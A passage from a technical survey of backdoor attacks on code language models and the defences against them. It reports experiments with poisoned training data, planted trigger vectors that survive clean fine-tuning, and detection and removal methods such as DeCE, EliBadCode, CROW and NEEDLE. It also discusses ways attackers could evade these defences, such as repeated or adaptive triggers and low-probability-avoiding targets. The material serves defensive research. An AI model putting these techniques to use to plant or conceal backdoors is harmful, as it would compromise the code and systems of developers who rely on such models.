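| Defects, CodeT5 | 99.1 / 60.5 | 69.4 / 60.2 | 84.6 / 56.1 | 64.2 / 56.4 | 74.8 / 52.3 | 4.3 / 59.6 |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 100 / 96.9 | 100 / 96.5 | 91.0 / 93.3 | 96.7 / 95.9 | 57.3 / 94.8 | 18.0 / 96.6 |
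| Clones, CodeT5 | 100 / 97.3 | 100 / 97.1 | 80.7 / 93.0 | 95.6 / 96.1 | 57.3 / 94.5 | 16.9 / 95.8 |
| Repair, CodeBERT | 99.5 / 83.3 | 74.9 / 83.3 | 14.6 / 83.0 | 47.6 / 47.8 | – | 2.4 / 83.1 |
| Repair, CodeT5 | 99.0 / 83.6 | 73.0 / 83.6 | 14.7 / 83.6 | 59.7 / 57.4 | – | 2.6 / 83.5 |

CodePurify has the lowest average attack success in all six rows and lowers scores on clean inputs by at most 1.5 points. ONION's deletions badly damage code repair, where the model has to reproduce most of its input. OSeqL's averages combine some success on dead code with almost complete failure on renamed identifiers. In clone detection with CodeBERT at 5% poisoning, OSeqL reduced attack success to 9.7% for grammatical dead code but left it at 97% or more for renaming.

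Clustering usually worked better on repair than its averages suggest. On each model, it brought attack success below 2% in six of the eight scenarios, often beating CodePurify, but it failed almost completely in one.

The figures for defect detection are harder to interpret because the detectors make many ordinary mistakes. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, a clean CodeBERT detector gave the attacker's label to between 21% and 46% of triggered functions. Many of the attacks counted in the 44.2% success rate after CodePurify may therefore be ordinary mistakes. The 4.3% rate for CodeT5 is suspiciously low, because it means that a detector with about 60% accuracy on clean code recognised almost 96% of the defective functions after the repair. One possible explanation is that the replacement text itself pushes CodeT5 towards the label "defective".

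The entropy check protects clean inputs. When the researchers repaired every input regardless of entropy, BLEU on code repair fell by 25% for CodeBERT and 32% for CodeT5. Checking a defect-detection input took 0.21 seconds with CodePurify, 0.45 with OSeqL and 2.47 with ONION, compared with 0.01 for the undefended model.

### Triggers that depend on a request

Methods that analyze only the code miss the query word that a code search backdoor also needs. *MT4DP* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests the query instead, by replacing a suspicious word with a synonym and checking whether the search results change more than they should.

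The method treats the ten most common words in the queries as possible triggers, because an attacker gains little from a word that few people search for. For each query that contains one, it creates two versions, replacing the word with a rare synonym in one and a mask in the other. It then rescores the original top 50 results against each version. If a snippet moves by $A$ ranks and its similarity to the query changes by $R$, its score for that version is $A^{0.7}R^{0.3}$. The method multiplies the scores from the two versions, rescales the products and averages them over the 50 snippets. It flags every query whose average is above the mean for all queries.

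In tests on CodeBERT with 1,000 queries, 100 of which activated a backdoor, the method averaged 19.45% precision and an F1 of 27.32%, compared with an F1 of 9.39% for ONION. These figures imply that it caught about 46 of the 100 poisoned queries and wrongly flagged about 190 clean ones. Its precision was about twice the 10% expected from random flagging. Average F1 was higher on a recurrent search model (39%) and lower on CodeT5 (21%).

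Two design choices limit the method. It uses the mean as the threshold, so it flags some queries even when the model is clean. It also relies on replacing words with synonyms, which disturbs a clean model considerably. In a preliminary test, replacing a word changed ranks by 86.9 on average in a clean model and 100.8 in a backdoored one.

Counting the flagged queries for each word makes the attacker's word easier to identify. In one test, the method flagged 63 of the 100 queries containing the attacker's word, and between 1 and 37 of those containing each of the other suspected words. Chen and colleagues could then find dead-code triggers by looking for text shared by the search results. This did not work for renaming triggers, because ordinary names also recur.

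For a model that writes code from a description, the trigger can sit entirely in the English text. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, study models that write Verilog, a language for describing chips. They expect attackers to hide triggers in requests about style or quality, because changing what the circuit must do would risk failing its tests. A small model therefore extracts the functional requirements from the user's specification. At every output step, the code model scores the possible next tokens twice, once from the full specification ($\ell_{\text{full}}$) and once from the extract ($\ell_{\text{key}}$). The method combines them as

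$$\ell=\ell_{\text{key}}+e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{key}}),$$

where $D$ is the root-mean-square difference over the whole vocabulary and $\beta=1.5$ by default. When the two sets of scores agree, the full specification has nearly its normal influence. When they disagree, the output moves towards the extract.

In tests of three attacks on three models, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 2.16% on the VerilogEval benchmark (156 tasks). On ResBench (56 tasks), it fell from about 93% to a reported 1.39%, although the study's results by setting give about 2.6% at the default $\beta$. The best alternatives left average rates of 23.93% on VerilogEval and 11.90% on ResBench. ONION did better on ResBench, whose descriptions are shorter, so a trigger makes up more of the text.

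The study reports that the defence preserved or improved the share of programs that passed their tests. But it measured this only on inputs with triggers, so it is unclear whether the defence lowers the pass rate on ordinary requests. The largest gain, 8.90 points for CodeLlama on VerilogEval, may also come from comparing different sets of tasks, because several of the percentages with the defence are consistent with 132 or 84 tasks but not with the full 156.

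Yang and colleagues also prove that no trigger can shift the output by more than $1/(\beta e)$, about 0.25 at the default setting, but the proof assumes that $D$ is as large as the shift, which need not be true. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, raising a single token's score by 10 gives $D=10/\sqrt{32000}\approx0.056$. The method then keeps about 92% of the shift, or 9.2. The test results suggest that the three attacks changed many scores at once, but an attacker who knew about the defence might concentrate the change on fewer scores.

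### Where the clues fail

Triggers don't have to be unusual text. When Li and colleagues asked people to rate how natural code looked, code with renamed identifiers scored 0.836, almost the same as the 0.852 for clean code. They also describe an attack in which a language model writes a different, plausible snippet for each poisoned example. This attack would be an obvious way to test whether unusual text reveals triggers, but the studies of KillBadCode and CodePurify left it out because it requires manual work, and Chen and colleagues could not reproduce it.

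Sun and colleagues tested two attacks that use CodeBERT to choose more natural-looking triggers. Average recall fell only slightly, to 96.48% and 94.93%, but one of the attacks still drew its triggers from the same five short names. They also tried a word that occurs in 61.48% of the Python functions. It looked natural but made a weak trigger, because it appeared with too many different outputs in training. An attacker might do better with several common words that rarely occur together, which would be hard to find with a method that scores one token at a time.

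Spreading or repeating a trigger defeats methods that remove one piece at a time. If the dead code appeared twice in the example, the detector would still predict "safe" with high confidence after either copy was removed. CodePurify would see only small changes in confidence and treat the function as clean. ONION had the same problem in the Verilog experiments, where one attack inserted a rare word three times. Removing the most suspicious token left attack success on VerilogEval between 86% and 94%, while removing the five most suspicious reduced it to between 29% and 47%.

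KillBadCode is similarly limited when trigger names vary. Its list of ten tokens was long enough for an attack that used five names, but it can't hold 50. Adaptive triggers, which choose new names for each function, could use more names than any practical list can hold.

Clean code can also match either clue. It sometimes contains dead code, though Sun and colleagues found that this dead code fits its context better than an attacker's. In a comparison of 20 clean and 20 poisoned snippets, the clean snippets' own dead code lowered perplexity by 0.267 on average, while the attacker's raised it by 0.150. The sample is small, and an unusual project could give quite different results.

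A more basic problem with the confidence clue is that it can flag code that really does make a function safe. Suppose the dead code in the example were instead a real check that returned early when the name was too long. That line alone would make the function safe, so removing it should change a good detector's prediction to "defective", just as removing the trigger does. CodePurify could then replace the check and report a defect that the original function doesn't have. Its small loss of clean accuracy suggests that this is uncommon in Devign, but developers should keep the original code and have someone review any changed prediction.

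In a Verilog specification, the trigger could be part of the functional requirements, such as a request for an extra debugging port, and the extractor would probably keep it. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this limit and tested a stricter version that uses only the circuit's name and its inputs and outputs. This version stopped every attack, but the share of generated programs that passed their tests fell from 45.94% to 17.10%.

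### Which methods work without poisoned fine-tuning data

CodeDetector and KillBadCode search training files for triggers, so they cannot find a trigger that is absent from those files. The other five methods can work even if the user's fine-tuning data is clean.

| Method | What it examines | What the defender needs | Needs poisoned training files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Live inputs, or training files in adapted form | A separate language model | No |
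| KillBadCode | Training files | About 2,000 clean snippets | Yes |
| CodeDetector | Training files | Gradients of a model trained on them, and a labelled test set | Yes |
| OSeqL | Live inputs | The suspect model's predictions | No |
| CodePurify | Live inputs | The suspect model's confidence, a model that fills masks, and preferably clean examples | No |
| MT4DP | Batches of search queries | The suspect model's rankings and similarity scores | No |
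| Semantic Consensus Decoding | Live specifications | The scores for every possible next token, and control over decoding | No |

The last requirement rules out services that return only finished text. The experiments with these five methods used models backdoored through poisoned task data, so the results may not carry over to a backdoor planted during pre-training.

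## Preventing a backdoor during training and removing it from a trained model

If data screening misses a few hundred poisoned examples, the backdoor can remain after retraining. A developer who controls the training can also protect the model by changing how strongly it learns from each example. Someone who has only the finished model has to remove the backdoor from its weights.

### A loss that discounts surprising outputs

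*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tracked five code models through each epoch, or full pass over the training data. Scores on clean code changed little, while the backdoor appeared abruptly. In one test, attack success jumped to nearly 90% by the third epoch. The models learned the common patterns early and the rare link between trigger and target later.

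They trace this to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a token in the training example, the loss for that token is $-\log p$ and its derivative is $-1/p$. When a poisoned example has malicious code as its target output and the model gives that code a very low probability, $p$ is close to zero and the derivative can be arbitrarily large in magnitude.

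A model computes $p$ from a raw score for each token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the target token's score has magnitude $1-p$. This never exceeds 1, so the word "unbounded" somewhat overstates the effect. But poisoned examples do gain influence relative to clean ones as training goes on. Once the model gives a typical clean token a probability of 0.95, the gradient for that token has magnitude 0.05, while the gradient for a malicious token with a probability of 0.001 has magnitude 0.999.

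Deceptive cross-entropy, or DeCE, mixes the correct answer into the model's prediction before computing the loss, so that the model appears to have partly learned the example already. Let $y$ be the vector with 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for every other token, $V$ the size of the vocabulary and $e$ the epoch. DeCE uses

$$y'=(1-\epsilon)\,y+\frac{\epsilon}{V},\qquad p'=\alpha^{e}p+(1-\alpha^{e})\,y',$$

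$$L=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{V}y'_{ti}\log p'_{ti},$$

where $T$ is the length of the output. The smoothing constant $\epsilon$ (here unrelated to the poisoning rate) is usually 0.05 or 0.1, and $\alpha$ lies between 0.985 and 0.995. Without smoothing, the models in their tests failed to learn the task at all.

Leaving the smoothing aside and writing $a=\alpha^e$, the derivative at $p=0$ is $-a/(1-a)$. With $\alpha=0.99$, its size is 99 in epoch 1 and about 4.5 in epoch 20. The pull on the raw score becomes

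$$(1-p)\cdot\frac{ap}{ap+1-a}.$$

The fraction is close to zero for tokens that the model finds very unlikely and close to $a$ for tokens that it expects.

| Probability of the training token | Pull, cross-entropy | Pull, DeCE, epoch 1 | Pull, DeCE, epoch 20 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.090 | 0.0045 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.346 |
| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

In epoch 1, DeCE reduces the most surprising token's influence on the model's weights by about 90% and barely changes the influence of the others. By epoch 20, that token has less influence than one the model already predicts well.

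Yang and colleagues used three data sets, two for writing code with embedded database queries and one for repairing bugs. They poisoned 5% of the examples for writing code and 1% of those for repair. The attack was meant to make the model produce a query condition that bypasses a password check or, for repair, an infinite loop. The table averages nine tests per model, with three triggers on each data set. Each pair gives BLEU on clean inputs, then the attack success rate in per cent. Generalised cross-entropy (GCE) is an older loss designed for mislabelled data.

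| Model | Clean data, BLEU | Poisoned, cross-entropy | Poisoned, GCE | Poisoned, DeCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CodeBERT | 62.1 | 60.9 / 65.5 | 60.3 / 1.4 | 60.9 / 0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.4 | 59.9 / 57.6 | 58.1 / 0.2 | 61.2 / 0 |
| CodeGen | 68.8 | 69.2 / 93.3 | 67.6 / 9.8 | 68.4 / 0 |
| CodeT5 | 70.1 | 69.5 / 97.0 | 65.3 / 10.1 | 68.9 / 0.01 |
| CodeT5+ | 69.9 | 68.8 / 96.6 | 70.1 / 10.7 | 70.1 / 0.01 |

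DeCE stopped the attack completely in 43 of the 45 tests and left a success rate of 0.05% in the other two. GCE came close in most tests but failed against dead code in bug repair, where the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time on both CodeT5 and CodeT5+.

Compared with training on clean data, DeCE lowered BLEU by at most 3.2 points on average. The largest single drop was 9.7 points, for GraphCodeBERT on a Java data set, but ordinary training on the same poisoned data lowered BLEU by 7.9 points, so the poisoned data probably caused most of the drop.

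BLEU doesn't show whether the code works. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests, the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved 32.9% after clean training, 26.8% after poisoned training and 31.7% after poisoned training with DeCE. The attack success rate fell from 63.4% to 1.2%. (The study gives the poisoning rate for this experiment inconsistently, as 1%, 5% or 10%.)

DeCE discounts tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, which suggests that an attacker could evade it by choosing a less conspicuous target than those in these tests. If the attacker promoted a choice that ordinary programmers also make, such as the insecure encryption mode in the code completion attacks, the target token might start with a probability of 0.3. DeCE would then keep about 97% of the pull on that token in epoch 1. An attacker could also add more poison so that the model learns the trigger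 among its early patterns. Yang and colleagues discuss this second option but did not test it.

DeCE gives less weight to rare but correct code for the same reason, so a developer should test the model on code that uses uncommon libraries as well as measure its average performance. DeCE also cannot remove a backdoor already in the checkpoint, because clean fine-tuning data contains no malicious tokens to give less weight to.

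### Looking for the backdoor in the weights

Ideally, someone could detect a backdoor from a trained classifier's weights alone, without any data or further training. Earlier research found a sign of backdoors in the weights of image classifiers. The last layer has one row of weights for each class. When researchers plotted the distribution of weights in each row, the distribution for the attacker's target class lay visibly to the right of the others.

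In *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024) looked for the same shift in code classifiers. They fine-tuned nine pre-trained models (CodeBERT, PLBART and seven versions of CodeT5 and CodeT5+) on poisoned data for defect detection and clone detection. The triggers were dead code for both tasks and renamed variables for defect detection only. The backdoors mostly worked well, with success rates of 93% to 99% for renaming and 97% to 100% for dead code in clone detection. The curves for the two classes showed no shift in any of the models.

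Hussain and colleagues then froze the pre-trained weights and trained only the last layer, so that any backdoor had to be in that layer. The renaming attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time in the four models they highlight, but the weights showed no major shift. They suggest that code models are large enough to spread a backdoor over many weights, and that code triggers need smaller changes than the image filters used in the earlier work.

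A simpler explanation may also be that the earlier layers learn the backdoor. A classifier with two labels decides by the sign of $(w_1-w_0)\cdot h$, where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the rows of the last layer's weight matrix and $h$ is the representation of the input. If the earlier layers learn to move $h$ into the "safe" region whenever the trigger is present, the last layer needs no unusual weights. Consistent with this, dead-code attacks on defect detection had very low success rates when the earlier layers were frozen. A plot of the weights' distribution also doesn't show which weight belongs to which feature, so the last layer could learn a new pattern without its plot changing.

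A second study by Hussain's group, described by Chen and colleagues, compared a poisoned CodeBERT with its clean counterpart layer by layer and also found no significant differences in attention weights and biases. Even if such a comparison did reveal a backdoor, a user who downloads a model would not normally have the clean counterpart.

### Fine-pruning

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that clean inputs activate least, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. The defender doesn't need to identify the backdoor first.

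1. Run a set of clean programs through the model and record the average activity of each neuron in a chosen layer.
2. Rank the neurons and remove the least active by setting their outputs to zero.
3. Measure accuracy on clean code after each round of removals, and stop when it falls by more than an agreed amount.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover the lost accuracy and disturb what is left of the backdoor.

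For $n$ clean programs, the activity of neuron $j$ is

$$A_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}|h_j(x_i)|,$$

where $h_j(x_i)$ is its output on program $x_i$, averaged over tokens in a Transformer. The method assumes that backdoor neurons are quiet on clean inputs. A network often has spare capacity, and a neuron that detects the trigger has nothing to respond to when the trigger is absent.

Four invented neurons show how the ranking can succeed or fail:

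| Neuron | Responds to | Activity, clean code | Activity, triggered code | Result |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| A | Array access | 0.90 | 0.85 | Kept |
| B | The trigger | 0.01 | 2.40 | Removed |
| C | Rare cryptography calls | 0.02 | 0.02 | Removed |
| D | Array access and the trigger | 0.70 | 2.10 | Kept |

Removing B helps, but removing C makes the detector worse at cryptography code. Fine-tuning can repair this damage only if the clean data contains enough cryptography code. D is active on clean code, so it stays in the model along with its part of the backdoor.

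Ordinary training doesn't force a backdoor to use idle neurons like B, because the loss depends only on the model's output. An attacker who controls the training can keep the backdoor out of the idle neurons by removing them, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and then putting the idle ones back.

Even without such an attacker, the backdoor may be spread across many neurons. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, found that a single direction in the activations captured most of the backdoor behaviour in two general-purpose language models. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons. Each of these neurons may also contribute to the model's normal behaviour, so ranking neurons individually may not reveal the backdoor.

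The defender can't tell from clean accuracy whether the pruning worked, and the final fine-tuning is unlikely to remove a backdoor that pruning missed. In *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) took code classifiers backdoored with renaming triggers and fine-tuned them on clean data amounting to 10% of the training set, but attack success stayed between 92% and 99%.

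### Reconstructing the trigger

Sun and colleagues use trigger inversion, which searches for a short piece of text that has the same effect as the attacker's trigger. The defender then trains the model to stop responding to that text, a step the paper calls unlearning. For the defect detector, a defender could search for a name that makes the model label all of 30 defective functions "safe". Such a name may exist for a clean model too, but it should be much easier to find for a backdoored one.

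Their method, EliBadCode, needs the model's weights and some clean, correctly labelled examples. It has six steps:

1. **Restrict the vocabulary.** The method targets triggers in the names of functions and variables, so it discards tokens that cannot appear in a name. For Java, this reduces CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838. The number of possible five-token sequences falls by a factor of about 320, though it is still around $10^{21}$.
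2. **Choose a position in each function.** The method masks one name at a time and measures how much the model's loss changes. It puts the candidate trigger at the name that matters least.
3. **Search for a trigger.** Starting from five random tokens, the method uses gradients to list 64 promising replacements for each token. It builds 64 candidates, each with one token replaced, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. It repeats this 100 times.
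4. **Identify the target.** The method runs the search once for each label. The attacker's label should have a much lower final loss than the others.
5. **Remove unnecessary tokens.** The method deletes each token of the reconstructed trigger in turn and keeps only those whose removal changes the loss by more than 0.15.
6. **Unlearn the trigger.** The method inserts the trigger into 20% of the clean examples and fine-tunes only the model's last layer.

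For a candidate trigger $t$ and label $y$, the search minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(s_i\oplus t),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the suspect model and $s_i\oplus t$ is function $s_i$ with the trigger inserted. With 30 functions, the 100 rounds involve about 192,000 evaluations per label.

The second step matters because a planted trigger works almost anywhere, while some other names change a prediction only in a particular place, for instance by replacing an informative function name. In one test, the search found a working trigger after 25 rounds with this step, which uses the least important positions, and after 52 rounds without it. At one of the more important positions, it found none in 100 rounds. Without a restricted vocabulary, the search failed and attack success stayed at 100%.

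Sun and colleagues tested CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder with three kinds of renaming trigger and 2% of the training data poisoned. The table shows percentages averaged over the three models. The clean score is accuracy for defect detection and F1 for clone detection.

| Task | Trigger | Attack success before | After | Clean score before | After |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defects | Fixed function name | 99.0 | 0.9 | 64.1 | 63.4 |
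| Defects | Fixed addition to a name | 99.8 | 2.6 | 63.8 | 62.6 |
| Defects | Adaptive names | 95.9 | 10.3 | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Clones | Fixed function name | 100 | 4.7 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Clones | Fixed addition to a name | 100 | 6.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 |
| Clones | Adaptive names | 94.4 | 15.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

The second row shows the study's main result, a fall in average attack success from 99.76% to 2.64%. With ONION, it was still 89.4%. The abstract reports an accuracy loss of 0.01%, but in the detailed results accuracy fell from 63.77% to 62.58%, or about 1.2 percentage points. The extra training data explains the rise in F1 on clone detection, because fine-tuning without any trigger raised it just as much.

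The very low success rates for defect detection suggest that the repair overshoots. Even a clean CodeBERT detector gave the attacker's label to at least 21% of triggered functions in the KillBadCode experiments. A repaired detector that does so for only 2.6% has probably learned that the trigger means "defective". The published objective would encourage this:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(f_\theta(s),y\big)-\sum_{\text{triggered}}L\big(f_\theta(s\oplus t),y^*\big)\Big],$$

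where $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained and $y^*$ is the attacker's label. The second term always improves when the model makes $y^*$ less likely. Elsewhere the study describes training on triggered examples with their correct labels, which should cause less overshoot if the examples include both safe and defective functions. Anyone using the method should test it on safe functions that contain the reconstructed trigger, since the repaired detector may wrongly flag them.

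In code search, the backdoor raised a snippet from the middle of the result list to about 10% from the top. The repair removed only part of this effect, moving the snippet back down to about 25%, while ordinary fine-tuning moved it down only to 15–16%.

The search took between 23 and 53 minutes. It used only 30 clean examples per class, though it failed with fewer than 20. The unlearning step used many more, about 1,090 functions for defect detection, and a defender must be able to trust the labels on all of them.

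The method can remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger exactly. In defect detection, the reconstructed trigger was six character edits away from the ten-character original, and the method still removed the backdoor. Longer triggers weakened the defence slightly. When the attacker's trigger had ten tokens, twice as many as the trigger the method searched for, the attack success rate after the repair was 4.8% for defect detection and 9.2% for clone detection.

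The study did not test dead code. The restricted vocabulary lacks the brackets and operators that dead code contains, so the search might recover some of the names in it but could not reproduce the whole statement.

EliBadCode can also check whether a model has a backdoor, by testing whether one label's loss is an outlier. It raised no false alarms on six clean models, whereas DBS, a method designed for English text, had a false positive rate of 50%. Six models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since zero out of six is compatible with a true rate of up to about 39%. It is also unclear how an outlier test works with two labels, because both losses are always equally far from their median, and a test based on that distance could never single one out. A defender would need a fixed threshold, or results from clean models for comparison.

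### Models that write code

Trigger inversion suits a defect detector because the model has only two possible outputs, and the defender can try each as the target. In code search the target is a word in the query, so Sun and colleagues had to search for the word and the code trigger together. A model that writes code could have almost any target. Even if the attacker makes it add only ten tokens, a vocabulary the size of CodeBERT's allows about $10^{47}$ possible sequences, and the defender must choose one as the target before the search has a loss to minimise.

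The defender could guess likely targets, such as a disabled certificate check or an always-true query condition, and run a search for each. This would miss any target the defender didn't guess. The search algorithm comes from research on finding text that makes chatbots obey harmful requests, and it can succeed on a model without a backdoor, so it could also produce false alarms.

Researchers have therefore tried to remove backdoors from generative models without knowing the trigger or the target. Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, start from the observation that a trigger makes a backdoored model's activations change more sharply from one layer to the next. With $H_t^{(l)}$ for the activations at token $t$ in layer $l$, they measure this change as

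$$L_{\text{cons}}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},H_t^{(l-1)}\big)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers and $T$ the number of tokens. The defender slightly alters the input vectors of clean examples in the way that increases this quantity most, as a substitute for the unknown trigger. Fine-tuning then minimises the ordinary loss on the clean examples plus a multiple of $L_{\text{cons}}$ on the altered ones.

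CROW was tested on CodeLlama models backdoored to add a fixed print statement to Python programs. It used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes on one graphics processor. It reduced the attack's success rate to 0.87% on the 7-billion-parameter version and from 72.97% to 2.99% on the 13-billion-parameter version.

The right amount of regularisation depended on the attack. When the backdoor made Llama-2 refuse requests, the attack still succeeded 19.63% of the time under the original setting, and a stronger setting brought this below 3%. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly tell that the stronger setting is needed.

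Later tests on other models were much less favourable. Kim and colleagues backdoored 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma and Qwen, two families of general-purpose language models, so that they inserted a secret key into generated code. They then tried CROW and three other fine-tuning defences. On Gemma, the best of the four left attack success rates of 2.5% and 0% for two types of trigger. On Qwen, none of the four reduced the rate below 74% for one trigger or 33% for the other. Across all six attacks on Gemma, including some that triggered insults or refusals, CROW reduced average attack success to 5% but also lowered the model's performance on standard benchmarks by 14.8%.

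Kim and colleagues' own method, NEEDLE, edits the weights directly, but it requires the defender to know the trigger. The defender runs prompts with and without the trigger and takes the difference between the average activations in each layer. After a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, this gives a backdoor direction $b$. In its simplest form, the edit replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the layer's output with

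$$W'=W-b\,(b^{\top}W).$$

Since $b^{\top}W'=0$, the edited matrix can no longer write anything along $b$.

In one test on Gemma, the simple edit increased harmful responses by 14 percentage points because the backdoor direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. The full method leaves four refusal directions unchanged and corrects for drift after each layer, which reduced the increase to 5.8 points.

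NEEDLE reduced code injection to 0% for both triggers on both models, with a loss of at most 1.3% on benchmarks. One competing defence also had access to the trigger but left attack success between 84% and 91.5%. The comparison is not quite fair, because NEEDLE used coding prompts to find its direction, while the other defence fine-tuned the model on general instructions. That fine-tuning may have taught the model to ignore the trigger in ordinary conversation but not in programming tasks.

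Two other works examine whether removing a known backdoor can help against unknown ones. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trains models with eight backdoors, removes one at a time and measures the effect on the rest. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) relies on internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. This approach would suit code models, where the defender rarely knows the target. However, the eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* change the language, sentiment, letter case or wording of ordinary text. A backdoor that alters one statement in a working program may not share enough with them to be removed along with them.

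## How a pre-training backdoor survives clean fine-tuning

Most of the defences so far deal with backdoors from poisoned task data. A pre-training backdoor is already in the checkpoint when the user downloads it. The attacker has to plant a backdoor that will cause wrong answers on a task whose labels the checkpoint has never seen, and that will survive fine-tuning that only the user controls.

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls a backdoor attack task-specific if the attacker knows what the victim will use the model for, and task-agnostic if not. Li and colleagues say they were the first to plant backdoors in code models during pre-training. They further trained published versions of two encoder-decoder models, PLBART and CodeT5, on CodeSearchNet, with a trigger in half of the examples. This took 60 hours for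 PLBART and 100 for CodeT5 on one server with four GPUs, so an attacker doesn't need the resources to build a model from scratch.

### A planted vector in place of a label

To classify a function, a model such as CodeT5 computes a vector for a special token that marks the end of the sequence. For fine-tuning, the user adds a small classifier that turns this vector into a label. The checkpoint doesn't have this classifier yet, so the attacker can't train it to answer "safe", but can decide in advance what the vector will be.

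Let $h(x)$ be this vector for program $x$ in the attacker's model, and $h_0(x)$ the same vector in a clean copy of the model whose weights never change. For a trigger function $t$ and a fixed vector $v$, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_{\text{clean}}\lVert h(x)-h_0(x)\rVert^2+\sum_{\text{triggered}}\lVert h(t(x))-v\rVert^2 .$$

The first sum keeps the model's representations of ordinary code close to those of the clean copy, so they remain just as useful for fine-tuning. The second sum moves the representation of every triggered program to the same point, whatever the program does. Li and colleagues build $v$ only from 1s and −1s, using all 1s for one of their two classification triggers and all −1s for the other.

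Suppose the vectors have four numbers, and the user has fine-tuned a defect detector on clean data. The detector computes the score $w\cdot h(x)+b$, where a positive score means "safe", and training produced $w=(0.6,-0.2,0.5,0.3)$ and $b=0.1$.

| Program | Vector | Score | Label |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Clean function without a flaw | (0.9, −0.3, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.92 | Safe |
| Clean function with a flaw | (−0.7, 0.4, −0.5, 0.1) | −0.62 | Defective |
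| Any function with trigger A | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1.3 | Safe |
| Any function with trigger B | (−1, −1, −1, −1) | −1.1 | Defective |

None of the user's training functions contained a trigger, and the attacker never used the labels "safe" and "defective". The user's own training linked the planted vectors to those labels.

Which label each trigger produces depends on the result of fine-tuning. Another user might end up with $w=(-0.5,0.1,-0.4,0.2)$ and the same bias. Trigger A would then score −0.5 and trigger B 0.7, so their labels would swap. The attacker can find out which trigger produces which label by sending the finished detector one program with each trigger.

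Opposite vectors get opposite labels whenever $|w\cdot v|$ is larger than $|b|$. In the first example, these values are 1.2 and 0.1. A classifier with several layers might not give opposite vectors opposite labels, but it still gives the same label to all programs with the same trigger, because it receives the same vector each time.

With more than two labels, the attacker may need many vectors to reach the target label. If each vector mapped to one of ten labels at random, 16 vectors would still miss the target about 19% of the time. The method allows more than 16 vectors, but Li and colleagues tested it only on tasks with two labels.

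Fine-tuning also changes the layers that compute the vector, so a triggered program will no longer map exactly to $v$. In the example, the label can survive a large shift. The distance from a vector $h$ to the boundary between the labels is $|w\cdot h+b|/\lVert w\rVert$, which is 1.51 for trigger A and 1.28 for trigger B. Both planted vectors have length 2, so with this classifier, fine-tuning would have to move a planted vector by at least 64% of its length to change its label.

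### An edit in place of a fixed output

For generation tasks, Li and colleagues trained the model to make a particular edit to the code in response to each trigger. In ordinary pre-training, the model receives a program with gaps and learns to reconstruct the original. When the program contained a trigger, the training target was the original with one change: an extra infinite loop, a missing statement, or a swapped operator, such as `!=` in place of `==`. The trigger's position determined which statement changed. For models that write code from an English description, the triggers were rare words in the description.

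The target function $r$, defined at the beginning, takes any correct output $y$ and returns an edited version, so the attacker can define it without knowing whether the user will fine-tune the model to translate or repair code. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi found such dynamic targets hard to install, but Li and colleagues could put triggers in half the examples.

The backdoor also worked in languages absent from the poisoned data. CodeSearchNet contains no C or C#, but the defect-detection functions are in C and the translation task uses C#. The triggers probably worked in these languages because they looked much like those in PHP or Java.

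### Attack success after fine-tuning

In every test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored checkpoint on clean data. The tests covered five tasks on seven data sets: defect detection, clone detection, translation between Java and C# in both directions, repair of shorter and longer Java functions, and writing Java from a description.

On defect and clone detection, attack success was between 97.97% and 100% for both models and both target labels. Ordinary mistakes can't explain this, because a detector without a backdoor would give a function much the same label whichever piece of dead code it contained. Here, almost every input got one label with one trigger and the opposite label with the other.

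The results for generation varied much more. The table gives CodeT5's results as percentages. Each pair lists the success rate for the targeted statement, then for the whole function. "Exact match" is how often the same model reproduced the reference answer on clean inputs.

| Task | Exact match | Insert a loop | Delete a statement | Change an operator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Java to C# | 66.7 | 96.2 / 55.2 | 87.1 / 31.9 | 66.5 / 40.5 |
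| C# to Java | 66.0 | 99.8 / 61.3 | 57.8 / 33.9 | 59.6 / 38.2 |
| Repair, shorter functions | 20.4 | 66.2 / 9.9 | 80.1 / 18.5 | 38.1 / 8.2 |
| Repair, longer functions | 6.6 | 64.3 / 3.6 | 86.5 / 5.0 | 66.6 / 6.2 |
| Description to Java | 21.2 | 83.8 / 11.7 | – | 14.1 / 6.0 |

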